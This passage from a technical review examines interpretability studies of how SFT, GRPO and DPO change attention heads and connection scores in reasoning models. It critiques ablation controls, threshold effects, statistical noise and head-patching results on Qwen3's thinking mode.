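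Two AIME problems show how the answers changed after training. One asks how long a woman's walk takes, including a stop at a coffee shop. The starting model repeated the same equations endlessly, while an SFT checkpoint and a GRPO checkpoint both reached the correct 204 minutes. The other asks for the largest real part of an expression in complex numbers. The starting model gave the correct answer, 540. The SFT checkpoint also found 540, but then rechecked its arithmetic and ended with a wrong answer. The GRPO checkpoint made an early sign error and did not reach the correct answer.

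### Removing the heads

If the emergent heads carry the new reasoning ability, removing them should hurt the trained model more than removing other heads. Park and colleagues tested this on the two distilled models by setting the outputs of five to ten heads to zero. For comparison, they zeroed heads found only in the starting model's circuit and heads from a circuit for TriviaQA, a set of factual quiz questions.

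The table gives their scores in percent. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. The last column converts the three mathematics scores into problems solved, based on 30 problems in each AIME and 83 in the AMC set.

| Model | Heads set to zero | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | AMC | GPQA | Mathematics problems solved, of 143 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 66.2 | 18.6 | 72 |
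| | Emergent heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 59.0 | 17.1 | 62 |
| | Starting-model heads | 30.0 | 23.3 | 53.0 | 12.1 | 60 |
| | TriviaQA heads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distilled 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 81.9 | 35.3 | 93 |
| | Emergent heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 78.3 | 35.8 | 95 |
| | Starting-model heads | 53.3 | 43.3 | 83.1 | 37.3 | 98 |
| | TriviaQA heads | 50.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 | 34.3 | 96 |

In the 1.5B model, zeroing the emergent heads lowered every score. AIME was the only benchmark where this did more damage than zeroing the starting-model heads, and it did less on AMC and GPQA. Across the three mathematics sets, the model solved 10 fewer problems with the emergent heads zeroed and 12 fewer with the starting-model heads zeroed. These totals are no evidence that the distilled model depends more on its emergent heads than on the starting-model heads its circuit had dropped.

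In the 7B model, zeroing the emergent heads raised the AIME'24 score from 40.0 to 53.3. Park and colleagues suggest that some emergent heads are unimportant or even confuse the model. *Causal Head Gating*, which learns an adjustable gate for each head, sorts heads into facilitating, interfering and irrelevant for a given task, and in principle removing an interfering head should improve the score. But zeroing the starting-model heads also raised the score to 53.3, and zeroing the TriviaQA heads raised it to 50.0, so the gain was not specific to the emergent heads.

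Chance could explain much of it. AIME'24 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points and the rise from 40.0 to 53.3 is only four problems. Near 40%, the standard error of one score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4\times0.6}{30}}\approx0.09$$

or about 9 percentage points. If the two runs were independent, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 13 points, as large as the rise itself. Comparing the runs problem by problem would narrow this somewhat. The same arithmetic applies to results that favour the thesis. Park and colleagues cite the 1.5B model's fall from 30.0 to 26.6 as an example of degradation, but it is a single problem.

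Averaging several answers per problem would also reduce the error. The researchers say they did this, but every AIME score in the table corresponds to a whole number of correctly solved problems, as it would with only one answer per problem.

They ran the same kind of ablation on the starting models, and argue that these models depend more on their own heads than on the emergent ones, the reverse of the distilled models. The results do not clearly show this reversal. On AIME'24, the 1.5B starting model's score fell from 13.3 to 9.0 without the emergent heads and to 8.3 without its own heads. The 7B starting model's score fell to 6.7 without the emergent heads but rose to 23.3 without its own heads.

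#### Heads that the starting model already needed

Ablating the heads that emerged during SFT had the largest effect. Setting a handful of them to zero lowered the score on AIME'24 from 13.3 to 0, on AMC from 38.5 to 0.05 and on MATH from 56.0 to 0.10. Park and colleagues report similar collapses at all checkpoints and interpret them as evidence that SFT built new reasoning pathways.

However, the scores without ablation in this comparison are those of the starting model, so the researchers appear to have removed the heads from the pre-SFT model, and it stopped working anyway. A head that the model already needed cannot be a new component. Its absence from the starting circuit would only mean that it scored too low on the particular contrast between clean and corrupted inputs.

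The collapse also does not show that these are reasoning heads. Zeroing the TriviaQA heads in the same starting model reduced the AIME'24 score to 0.05 and the AMC score to 3.4. Removing a few general-purpose heads from a 1.5B model can ruin almost any kind of answer, so a collapse in math scores is not enough to establish what the heads do.

Other studies use controls that would help here. *CircuitLens* (2026) tests each head on 50 olympiad-style problems and 50 single-step sums to find heads that matter specifically for hard problems. If disrupting a head damages performance on both equally, the head would not count as reasoning-specific. Even with this comparison, the study calls the heads it finds "reasoning-sensitive" and does not claim a verified causal pathway. *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks* found that zeroing the heads that matter most for one retrieval task also damages many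 other tasks within the same model. Restoring the clean outputs of the zeroed heads recovered much of the lost log-probability, while restoring random heads, low-ranked heads or other heads from the same layers did not.

Park and colleagues report no ablation of random heads. Since the SFT heads lie mostly in the middle and late layers, the fairest comparison would ablate many random sets of the same size from the same layers. If the model still worked after most of these ablations, the collapse would at least show that the SFT heads matter more than other heads in those layers.

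### Turning heads up and down

The researchers also strengthened and weakened emergent heads inside the starting model. Multiplying a head's output by 1.3 imitates how training might strengthen the head. If the head helps solve a kind of problem, strengthening it should help and halving its output should hurt, at least for small changes.

| Change to the starting model | AIME'24 | AMC | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
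| None | 13.3 | 38.5 | 56.0 |
| SFT heads × 1.3 | 0 | 37.3 | 58.2 |
| GRPO heads × 1.3 | 3.3 | 30.1 | 60.2 |
| GRPO heads × 0.5 | 3.3 | 42.1 | 63.0 |

The GRPO heads in this table come from step 100 of the GSM8K run. Park and colleagues found that halving the heads' strength sharply lowers AIME'24 scores but raises MATH and AMC scores. They infer that the heads suit AIME-style problems, which is plausible because the circuit came from AIME inputs. But strengthening the same heads lowers AIME'24 scores just as much. MATH scores rise with either change, but more when the heads are weakened.

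The AIME'24 change is only three problems, so it may be noise. The MATH gains are less likely to be. If the scores come from the common 500-problem subset, the standard error of each is about 2.2 points, and a rise from 56 to 63 is more than twice the standard error of the difference. These heads do seem to affect mathematical answers in the starting model, but in the opposite direction from what we would expect if training improved mathematics by strengthening them. Stronger heads might still help in combination with other changes from training, but this experiment cannot test that because it leaves all other weights unchanged.

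Strengthening the single emergent head at step 2,500 of the OpenR1-Math-220k run made little difference. The AMC score fell slightly, the MATH score rose slightly, and the AIME'24 score hardly changed.

### Thinking on and off in Qwen3-8B

Qwen3-8B can answer with or without thinking using the same weights, which lets us compare the two modes. With thinking on, the model writes its reasoning between two markers before it answers, whereas with thinking off, the prompt contains an empty reasoning block and the model answers directly. It scores 80.0 on AIME'24 with thinking and 30.0 without.

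Park and colleagues found no heads that were only in the thinking-on circuit. The thinking-off circuit had many extra heads, which they interpret as compensation for the missing written reasoning. When they zeroed some of these heads with thinking off, AIME'24 rose from 30.0 to 36.6, AIME'25 from 13.3 to 20.0 and GPQA from 44.9 to 49.4, while AMC fell from 67.4 to 61.4. Each AIME gain is only two problems. Halving these heads instead of zeroing them lowered AIME'24 to 20.0 but raised AIME'25 to 23.3.

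If the extra heads were compensating, removing them should hurt performance, but with one attempt per problem it mostly did not. Park and colleagues therefore sampled up to 64 answers per AIME'24 problem. The intact model kept a slight lead in pass@k as $k$ grew, and they suggest that its extra heads help it explore more varied solutions. They also report success@k, the share of problems with a correct answer among the first $k$ samples in the order the model generated them. The ablated model led on this measure for one or two attempts, which they describe as greater efficiency.

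Success@k adds no real information beyond pass@k. The model draws its answers independently with the same settings, so the first two are no more likely to include a correct one than any other two. Both measures therefore have the same expected value, but success@k is noisier because it uses fewer of the samples. An early lead on only one measure is most likely due to chance.

Even without dedicated thinking heads, the switch can be concentrated in a small part of the model. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* studied which heads in Qwen3 models attend to the empty reasoning block. About 90% of heads give the block less than 1% of their attention, and only five to seven heads per model give it at least 10%. The researchers blocked attention from the response to the empty block in chosen heads and, for comparison, in randomly chosen ones. On 90 fixed responses, a small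 group of heads carried most of the signal that keeps the original model from thinking.

These results are compatible. A head that reads the empty block has nothing to read when thinking is on, so a search for heads exclusive to thinking would not find it. A few heads could detect the block and many later heads could respond to it, which would make the thinking-off circuit large. Its size would then reflect how many components the instruction affects, whether or not they compensate for anything.

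The list of heads changed a great deal without any change in the weights, so what looks like a new circuit can come entirely from a difference in the inputs.

### Opening phrases

The inputs differ in the training comparisons too. Park and colleagues build these inputs from the opening words of answers, and swap which opening is clean and which is corrupted between the starting model and the trained one.

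The circuit will include heads that respond to the change from "Okay, so" to "To determine", but it may include no heads that would later carry out the algebra, because the model has written none of the solution by the end of these opening words. One example opening, "To determine the molecular", seems to come from a chemistry question, so the subject may have changed along with the style in some pairs.

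Some of the results fit a circuit for style. L0H8, a head in the first layer, emerges in SFT and in both GRPO runs. A first-layer head has access only to the tokens and their positions, because no earlier component has processed them. It can easily register which words open the answer but cannot itself carry an intermediate result, though it could still supply later heads with information useful for reasoning.

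The way solutions open may also explain the contrast between SFT and GRPO. An SFT checkpoint began its solution to the walking problem with "Okay, let's try to figure out this problem", as DeepSeek-R1 might. A GRPO checkpoint repeated the problem, then continued with "First, let's establish the relationships", which is much closer to the starting model's style. If the number of emergent heads partly measures how far a model has adopted the "Okay, so" style, SFT and distillation will yield many such heads and GRPO few, even if all three methods changed the model's mathematical reasoning equally.

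Park and colleagues also drew another AIME circuit for the distilled 7B model, using an answer sampled without the explicit marker that opens the reasoning. This circuit was visibly more complex than the one with the marker, although both came from the same weights. They compare it to the thinking-off circuit of Qwen3-8B and again suggest that the model is compensating.

Opening words can still matter, as the "Alright" experiment showed, so a head that makes such an opening more likely, or responds strongly to it, could affect the final answer. But saying that a head triggers an ability the model already had is a weaker claim than saying that the model gained a new head for reasoning.

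To test this, researchers could give the starting model and the trained model the same clean and corrupted inputs. They could also keep the opening fixed and change a number in the problem, as *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* changes one fact or rule in a logic puzzle. Heads that emerged under this contrast would have to respond to the problem's content.

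### A fixed threshold

A head also needs an edge with a score of at least 0.1 to stay in the simplified circuit. The limit of 5,000 edges is large enough to include all 336 heads, yet only 56 are in the starting model's circuit, so in most cases the threshold seems to determine whether a head is included. A head whose best edge scores 0.099 before training and 0.101 afterwards counts as emergent, and it drops out of the circuit again if the score falls back to 0.099.

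Small random fluctuations in head scores can produce the full GRPO pattern. Suppose 20 heads each have a true score of 0.095, and random variation with a standard deviation of 0.01 affects each head independently at each checkpoint. Each head then passes the threshold about 31% of the time, so a typical checkpoint has about six emergent heads, usually not the same six as at the previous checkpoint. Over 25 checkpoints, almost all 20 will have appeared at least once. A researcher would see a small set of emergent heads that kept changing and a much longer cumulative list, even though the heads themselves had not changed.

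A shared shift in the scores could make the number of heads follow the reward, though independent noise would not. EAP-IG scores are in the units of the metric, so they all tend to grow if the model starts to distinguish more sharply between the two inputs. In the example, a 5% rise in every score would raise the expected number of heads above the threshold from about six to about ten. If the model also tends to earn more reward when its predictions become sharper, the number of heads and the reward will rise together without any head causing the improvement. This assumes the researchers apply the threshold to unscaled scores.

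GRPO's lower learning rate may add to the contrast with SFT. Larger updates can push a score far above the threshold, where it stays, while smaller ones may leave it near the threshold. Park and colleagues tested part of this by running GRPO at $2\times10^{-5}$, twenty times the rate in their main runs and half the SFT rate. The number of heads still fluctuated along with the reward, so the low learning rate is unlikely to be the only reason for the turnover.

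Some of the turnover may be real. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), a later GRPO study, trained models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on tic-tac-toe and examined their activations every 300 steps. It found that training changed which features dominated the middle of the network, without adding or removing information about the game's concepts. The paper notes that this method would miss a circuit that appeared and vanished between two checkpoints. Park and colleagues extracted circuits every 100 steps, so they had a better chance of catching short-lived changes. To show that these changes aren't noise, they would need to extract several circuits from a single checkpoint, using different problems for each, and show that these vary less than circuits from successive checkpoints.

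### Replies and missing checks

Park and colleagues offer two further analyses in support of their head counts. The first measures how each head's share of the total attribution score changed. They average this change over five GRPO checkpoints, from step 500 to step 2,500, and over SFT checkpoints 200 steps apart. The heads with the largest changes broadly match those that appear most often in the circuits.

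This partly answers the threshold objection. Averaging favours heads that changed consistently, and using shares removes the effect of a rise in all scores. But edges below the threshold still contribute nothing. The scores also come from the same kind of prompts, so the measure would reproduce any effect of the opening phrases.

The second analysis uses SAEs to compare Llama-3.1-8B with its distilled version, and Park and colleagues take it as support for specialised additions to the original model. It is a useful check because it uses different units and a different model. But it does not separate the heads within a layer, so it cannot confirm findings about any particular head. It also covers only distillation, which means it cannot confirm that heads come and go during GRPO.

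The revised version still lacks several basic checks besides the random-head control. Park and colleagues do not repeat any training run with a different random seed, so they cannot say whether another GRPO run would recruit the same heads. Their two GRPO runs on different data give limited evidence that it would, since L0H8 and L5H1 appear in both lists. They also do not report faithfulness scores, although their method includes that test, so readers cannot tell how much of the measured behaviour each checkpoint's circuit accounts for. One appendix gives 100 interpolation steps for EAP-IG and another gives 5 to 8, so it is unclear which setting they used.

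Park and colleagues leave gentler alternatives to zero ablation, such as inserting activations from other inputs, to future work. They also acknowledge that one head can serve several functions. On logic puzzles, *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* found three heads, L10H1, L10H2 and L11H12, that each help read facts, rules and the conditions of rules. If an emergent head also serves several functions, training may have brought it into the circuit by changing just one of them, while setting the head to zero removes them all.

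## Stronger and more varied connections after online reinforcement learning

In a September 2025 study that later appeared at ICLR 2026, Zhang and colleagues scored every connection in a model before and after post-training and compared the two sets of scores as a whole, without extracting a circuit or tracking which heads enter it, as Park and colleagues did. They report that online reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on answers it has just written, makes the average connection stronger and spreads the scores more evenly, while DPO does not do this consistently.

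### Four pairs of models

The main comparison uses four pairs of public models with about 7 billion parameters. Each pair is one model before and after further training.

| Pair | Starting model | Further training | Accuracy on MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | Instruction-tuned on mathematics | GRPO on GSM8K and MATH | 46.2 → 52.6 |
| Mistral | SFT on MetaMATH | PPO on GSM8K and MATH, with a reward for each step | 29.1 → 32.6 |
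| Distilled-Qwen | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GRPO on mathematics and code | 88.4 → 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | SFT on MATH and Numina-Math | Iterative DPO | 75.7 → 82.6 |

In the DeepSeek-Math and Mistral pairs, a trained reward model scored the answers, so these are not strictly examples of RLVR.

### Three measures of the connections

The nodes in this graph are whole attention and MLP blocks, so all the heads in a layer count as one node. DeepSeek-Math has 30 layers and therefore 60 blocks. The first block receives only the token embeddings, the second receives the embeddings and the first block's output, and so on, which gives $60\times61/2=1{,}830$ connections.

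Each score estimates how much the loss on the first part of the model's own solution would rise if the connection carried no signal. The researchers used questions that both models answered correctly at similar length. For each of three datasets (MATH, GSM8K and College Math), they drew 100 pairs of solutions at each of four truncation lengths (3%, 10%, 30% and 50% of the average solution length).

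Let $W_{oi}^{(k)}$ be the score of the connection from output $o$ to input $i$ on solution $k$. Activation intensity is the average absolute score over all $n$ solutions, $n_o$ outputs and $n_i$ inputs:

$$\text{intensity}=\frac{1}{n\,n_o n_i}\sum_{k,o,i}\left|W_{oi}^{(k)}\right|$$

Information complexity is the entropy of a histogram of these absolute scores:

$$\text{complexity}=-\sum_b p_b\log(p_b+\epsilon)$$

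Here $p_b$ is the share of scores in bin $b$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The result is about 0 if every score falls in one bin. All the reported values are low, between 0.01 and 0.41. A value of 0.29, for example, means that a single bin holds at least 74% of the scores.

Kurtosis is high when a few scores lie far from all the others. The researchers compute it for each solution and average the results:

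$$\text{kurtosis}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_k\left[\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{o,i}\left(W_{oi}^{(k)}-\mu^{(k)}\right)^4}{\left(\operatorname{mean}_{o,i}\left(W_{oi}^{(k)}-\mu^{(k)}\right)^2\right)^2}-3\right]$$

where $\mu^{(k)}$ is the mean score on solution $k$. For a sense of scale, suppose a few of DeepSeek-Math's 1,830 connections have the same large score and all the rest score zero. Six such connections give a kurtosis of about 300, and ten give about 180.

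None of the three measures depends on which connection has which score, so all three would stay the same if training swapped the scores of two connections.

### What changed after training

The table shows the results on MATH at the longest truncation available for each pair. The missing lengths did not fit in GPU memory.

| Pair and training | Truncation | Intensity (× 10⁻⁴) | Complexity | Kurtosis |
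|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, GRPO | 50% | 5.64 → 6.02 | 0.271 → 0.293 | 303 → 189 |
| Mistral, PPO | 50% | 3.58 → 4.05 | 0.045 → 0.322 | 285 → 220 |
| Distilled-Qwen, GRPO | 10% | 4.51 → 5.59 | 0.111 → 0.196 | 1,270 → 920 |
| Qwen2.5, DPO | 30% | 4.39 → 4.21 | 0.110 → 0.134 | 849 → 761 |

The three online pairs give 30 comparisons across all datasets and truncations. Intensity rose in 26 of them, complexity rose in 24 and kurtosis fell in 27. DeepSeek-Math's intensity fell on College Math at every length except 50%, and on GSM8K at 3%. All three rises in kurtosis, each at 3%, and all five falls in complexity were in Mistral. There were no exceptions at 50%, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the pattern is robust.

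However, the 30 comparisons come from only three training runs, so they are much weaker evidence than 30 independent results. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026), which calibrates its measurements against the variation between repeated runs, describes this study as the sharpest apparent conflict with its own results. It used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, so its results may not apply to models trained by updating all their weights.

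The DPO results are weaker than the others but don't reverse them. Intensity rose in 3 of 11 comparisons, fell in 7 and stayed the same in one, never changing by more than 5%. Complexity rose at every length on GSM8K but fell on College Math at every length except 3%. Kurtosis fell in all 11 comparisons, by 9% to 18%, whereas in DeepSeek-Math it usually fell by more than a third.

The DPO model also improved by 6.9 points on MATH, slightly more than DeepSeek-Math did after GRPO. A model can therefore get better at mathematics without a rise in average intensity.

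Complexity is probably the least reliable of the three measures. In the Mistral starting model, complexity on MATH rises from 0.034 to 0.141 and then falls to 0.041 as the truncation lengthens from 3% to 30%. If the bins have equal widths and cover the range up to the largest score, one extreme score can widen every bin and put nearly all the other scores in the first.

### Does sampling recruit unused pathways?

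Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the source of the training text. They think SFT leads the model to rely on a few strong connections because it repeats a fixed set of solutions. Online reinforcement learning keeps sampling new solutions from the current model, so the model has to handle a wider range of text and starts to use pathways that SFT left inactive. GRPO also gives larger weights to rare correct answers, which should favour pathways that help with hard problems. DPO learns from a more static set of pairs, so it puts less pressure on the model to use new pathways.

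No pair includes the model before SFT, so the data cannot show that SFT concentrated the scores. Also, no starting model received more SFT instead of reinforcement learning, and extra training of any kind might have spread the scores out.

The comparison with DPO has a similar problem, because the pairs differ in starting model, data and reward as well as in algorithm. This DPO model's data also changed during training. According to the model card, RLHFlow's *Qwen2.5 7B DPO*, the developers sampled new responses from the latest model in each round. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), who trained it, paired the best and worst of these responses according to a rule-based reward. The study of connections acknowledges that DPO data may be refreshed periodically. In that case, DPO differs from PPO and GRPO only in how often the model samples, which is a smaller difference than that between "static"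 and "online".

The same developers released PPO and DPO models that would have allowed a closer comparison, since both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B without SFT and used prompts from the same two datasets. Scoring those two models would remove most of the differences between the pairs. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues used this kind of control to compare reinforcement learning with SFT, training both kinds of model from one base model on identical data.

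DPO's weight changes do not obviously differ from those of online methods either. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that PPO, GRPO and DPO all changed only 5% to 30% of a model's parameters, spread across nearly all of its weight matrices. Methods with similar sparsity could still produce different connection scores, but this finding does not independently support a sharp divide between online methods and DPO.

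The proposed explanation also says that reinforcement learning strengthens several distinct reasoning paths for the same question, which might help the trained model solve more problems when it can make many attempts. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) tested the same DeepSeek-Math pair on GSM8K and MATH and found that GRPO improved majority voting, where the most common of $k$ answers counts, but did not improve pass@k, where one correct answer among $k$ is enough. In this pair, the model with more varied connection scores did not solve a wider range of problems.

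### The temperature experiment

Zhang and colleagues also trained their own models to test whether the internal changes cause the gain in accuracy. They applied a variant of GRPO to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, with four answers per question and a limit of 200 tokens per answer. A correct answer earned 3 points, a number close to the right one earned partial credit, and a completely wrong answer lost half a point.

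They compared sampling temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a higher value makes unlikely tokens more common.

At 0.6, intensity peaked around step 120, complexity rose sharply between steps 100 and 120, and kurtosis fell. At 1.0, intensity reached a lower peak, complexity declined in the middle of training, and kurtosis fell less. Test accuracy reached 51.2% at 0.6 but stalled at around 36.5% at 1.0. The researchers conclude that stronger and more diverse connections are a key mechanism behind the improvement, not a by-product of it.

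The experiment does not show that stronger connections cause the gain in accuracy. Temperature changes which answers the model samples, and therefore the rewards and weight updates. Both the connection scores and the accuracy depend on those updates, so they would change together even if neither affected the other. A direct test would set the strengthened connections in the trained model to their values from before training and check whether the gain disappears.

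The result also seems to conflict with the idea that wider sampling recruits more pathways, because the higher temperature produced a larger spread of rewards within each group of answers but smaller internal changes. Zhang and colleagues argue that this extra variety was mostly noise and that only effective exploration recruits useful pathways. That is plausible, but the experiment measures effective exploration only by how well the model learned.

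A model could also score higher under the 200-token limit just by learning to state its answer before the cutoff. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that short reinforcement learning runs mainly made answers on GSM8K and MATH easier for the grader to extract. The internal features that grew with the reward responded mostly to paragraph breaks, newlines and the boundaries between steps.

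### What else can raise a score

Each score multiplies a block's output by the gradient of the loss, so it can change without any new route through the model. The gradient depends heavily on the probability the model assigns to the tokens it generates. When a token's probability rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the size of the gradient at its logit falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and scores at that position tend to shrink about tenfold, even if the blocks' outputs stay the same size. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also warns that edge attribution patching is unreliable where the gradient is near zero.

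This effect may be large in the Mistral results. On MATH, the starting model's intensity is about 700 times lower at the 3% truncation than at 10%, although the weights are identical. This is probably because the model nearly always opens its solutions with the same few words and is almost certain of them. PPO then raised the intensity at 3% almost fourfold on MATH and more than sixfold on College Math, the largest relative increases in the study. Both increases could result from the model becoming slightly less certain of its opening words.

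Certainty is a less obvious explanation for the rise in scores at longer truncations, because reinforcement learning often makes a model more certain of its text, which would lower the scores. Each model's loss would help settle the question, but the study does not report it.

A score can also rise when one block's output grows relative to the others. If every output doubled, though, the scores would stay the same, because these models normalise the residual stream before each block and the gradients would therefore halve.

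Rescaling can't explain the fall in kurtosis, because multiplying all the scores on a solution by the same number leaves kurtosis unchanged. The fall suggests that the scores became less concentrated, but this could happen because the strongest connections weakened, without any dormant ones becoming active. Such weakening could also explain why another of the study's measures, the correlation between connection scores on different solutions, fell after training. A few strong connections that appear in every solution keep this correlation high, so it drops when they weaken.

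Differences in wording could also contribute. Researchers could check this by scoring both models on both sets of solutions. It would also help to look separately at the tokens where the models disagree. Qwen Pilot's *Sparse but Critical* describes a trained model as behaving almost identically to its starting model except at a small number of decision points, so an average over the whole excerpt mostly reflects the tokens where the models agree.

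### Broad change and particular components

Even a real change in the scores would not show which components the improvement depends on. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, therefore measure each block's activation (the size of its output) separately from its control over the answer. To measure control, they multiply the block's output by a gate, normally set to 1, and calculate how the log-probability of a correct answer responds to a small change in the gate. Activation followed almost the same pattern across different kinds of task, scoring about 99.6 on a scale where 100 means a single shared pattern. The pattern of control scored 82.8 after GRPO, so tasks with nearly the same activation depended on somewhat different blocks.

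This criticism applies only partly to Zhang and colleagues, whose scores already include a gradient. The control measure is also limited because it measures only the trained model's sensitivity, so a block that mattered just as much in the starting model would also score high.

The four pairs support a broad statistical finding that attribution scores are usually somewhat larger, and less dominated by a few connections, after online reinforcement learning. The evidence covers mathematics in models of up to about 7 billion parameters. It neither confirms nor contradicts the emergent heads reported by Park and colleagues, because each connection here combines the outputs of about 30 heads.

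The size of the change does affect which heads pass their fixed threshold, though. On MATH, average intensity rose by 7% to 24% in the online pairs shown above, and a similar rise in head-level scores would bring some heads into the circuit.

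## One attention head that carries much of a change made by reinforcement learning

*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (October 2026) tests attention heads one at a time, whereas Zhang and colleagues scored whole attention blocks. It does this by copying a single head's output from a trained model into the original. In Qwen3-8B, one head reproduces 44% of a shift that reinforcement learning made in the model's activations. The shift is towards thinking, even though the prompt tells the model not to think.

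### Thinking with the thinking switched off

The empty reasoning block used to turn off thinking in Qwen3 models does not completely suppress reasoning. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B still wrote phrases such as "wait" after an empty block. On AIME'24, it averaged 4,062 tokens per answer and got 24% right, compared with 11,394 tokens and 63% with thinking on.

The thinking-leakage study trained Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B with GRPO, using LoRA adapters in every layer. Each training step sampled five answers to each of 256 mathematics problems and rewarded only a correct final answer. The study then tested the models on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024. Thinking was off during both training and testing.

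Accuracy in the 8B model rose from 0.17 to 0.43 in 67 steps. The answers also changed in style:

| Model | Answer length (tokens) | Reflection words per answer | Think win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2,700 → 7,200 | 1.3 → 13.0 | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3,000 → 6,300 | 2.1 → 9.5 | 86% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,500 → 4,700 | 1.2 → 3.3 | 84% |

Reflection words are expressions such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". For the think win rate, the researchers used the original model to score each answer by how much more probable its tokens are after an open reasoning block than after an empty one. The win rate is the chance that an answer from the trained model outscores one of the original model's thinking-off answers, so it starts at 50%.

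The drift is partial. With thinking on, the original models write 16,000 to 18,000 tokens per answer, including about 120 to 130 reflection words, and the 8B model reaches an accuracy of 0.74.

When the researchers exaggerated the training by tripling the 8B model's weight changes, they saw a stranger sign of drift. About half of the answers contained the marker that closes a reasoning block, although the prompt had already closed it. The original model never wrote this marker in 1,260 thinking-off answers. Across all the exaggerated models, the marker typically came 91% of the way through the answer, compared with 92% when thinking is on. Accuracy peaked at 0.72, just below the original model's thinking-on score. This is only weak evidence of a ceiling, because larger multiples made answers run into the length limit.

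The reward doesn't depend on style, but it may have caused the drift indirectly. GRPO reinforces correct answers, and these tended to be slightly more like thinking than incorrect answers to the same question, by 3.0 percentile points on the judge's score.

### Measuring the shift inside the model

Longer answers could change a model's activations even if its weights had stayed the same. The researchers therefore had every model read the same text, the original model's own thinking-off answers to the 90 problems. They averaged the residual stream at a middle layer over all the answer tokens and computed two differences:

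$$\mathbf v=\bar{\mathbf h}_{\text{original, on}}-\bar{\mathbf h}_{\text{original, off}}\qquad\boldsymbol\delta=\bar{\mathbf h}_{\text{trained, off}}-\bar{\mathbf h}_{\text{original, off}}$$

The vector $\mathbf v$ is the effect of switching thinking on, with the weights and the answer text held constant. The vector $\boldsymbol\delta$ is the effect of training, with the prompt and the text held constant. The thinking activation shift measures how far training moved the model along $\mathbf v$:

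$$\alpha=\frac{\langle\boldsymbol\delta,\mathbf v\rangle}{\lVert\mathbf v\rVert^2}$$

A value of 0 means no movement in that direction, and 1 means as much movement as switching thinking on causes. After training, $\alpha$ was 0.56 in the 8B model, 0.40 in the 4B model and 0.21 in the 1.7B model. Estimating $\mathbf v$ and $\boldsymbol\delta$ on different problems changed these values by at most 0.01.

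The measure does not include movement at right angles to $\mathbf v$. In the 8B model, that part of the change was 0.58 times the length of $\mathbf v$, about as large as the movement towards thinking.

The researchers also used $\alpha$ to check their explanation of the drift. A single GRPO update to the original 8B model raised $\alpha$ by 0.0075. When they shuffled the advantages within each group of answers, the update lowered $\alpha$ by 0.0022.

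### Heads that read the empty block

The few heads that attend to the empty block carry most of the signal that keeps the original models from thinking. The table gives the original models' $\alpha$ after the researchers cut off attention from the answer to that block.

| Heads with attention to the block removed | 8B | 4B | 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.13 |
| The 5% that attend to it most | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
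| A random 5% | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| The 1% that attend to it most | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.11 |

In the larger models, blocking 5% of the heads (58 heads) moved the activations most of the way to the thinking state. It also moved the models' next-token probabilities 72% to 77% of the way towards those with thinking on.

The probability figures leave out the first token of the answer, where the two modes differ most. The KL divergence between their predictions is 17 to 20 nats at that token, and only 0.02 to 0.03 nats per token afterwards. The intervention does not apply to the last token of the block, where the model predicts the first answer token. This omission matters because, in the "Alright" experiment, changing the first word alone recovered a third of a GRPO gain.

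Heads that attend to the block may affect more than reasoning style. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied how Qwen3-4B responds to harmful requests and found heads, such as L10H16, that attend to the empty block when thinking is off. Removing these heads weakened an internal refusal signal more than removing random heads did.

### Copying one head at a time

The main experiment tests whether individual heads also carry the change made by reinforcement learning. It has four steps:

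1. The original model and the trained model both read the same thinking-off prompt and the first 2,048 tokens of a recorded answer.
2. At every position, the researchers replace the output of one head in the original model with the output of the same head in the trained model.
3. The rest of the original model runs as usual, and they measure its $\alpha$ three quarters of the way up the network, at layer 27 of 36 in the larger models and layer 21 of 28 in the smallest.
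4. They divide this by the trained model's own $\alpha$ at that layer. The ratio is the head's patching effect.

They repeated this for every head up to the measuring layer (864 heads in each of the larger models and 336 in the smallest). The table lists the three heads with the largest effects in each model.

| Model | Head | Patching effect | Share of its attention on the empty block |
|---|---|---|---|
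| Qwen3-8B | L18H19 | 44% | 25.2% |
| | L25H28 | 26% | 8.6% |
| | L20H5 | 17% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | L18H19 | 37% | 27.5% |
| | L20H5 | 17% | 8.1% |
| | L17H25 | 10% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | L19H13 | 54% | 18.7% |
| | L16H9 | 30% | 8.7% |
| | L20H15 | 24% | 5.3% |

(This study counts layers and heads from 1, whereas the names in Park and colleagues' study start from 0.)

The highest of 864 noisy scores usually overestimates the true value, so the researchers ranked the heads on 30 answers and measured the top ten again on the other 60. The leading heads scored 44% in the 8B model, 37% in the 4B and 56% in the 1.7B, almost the same as before.

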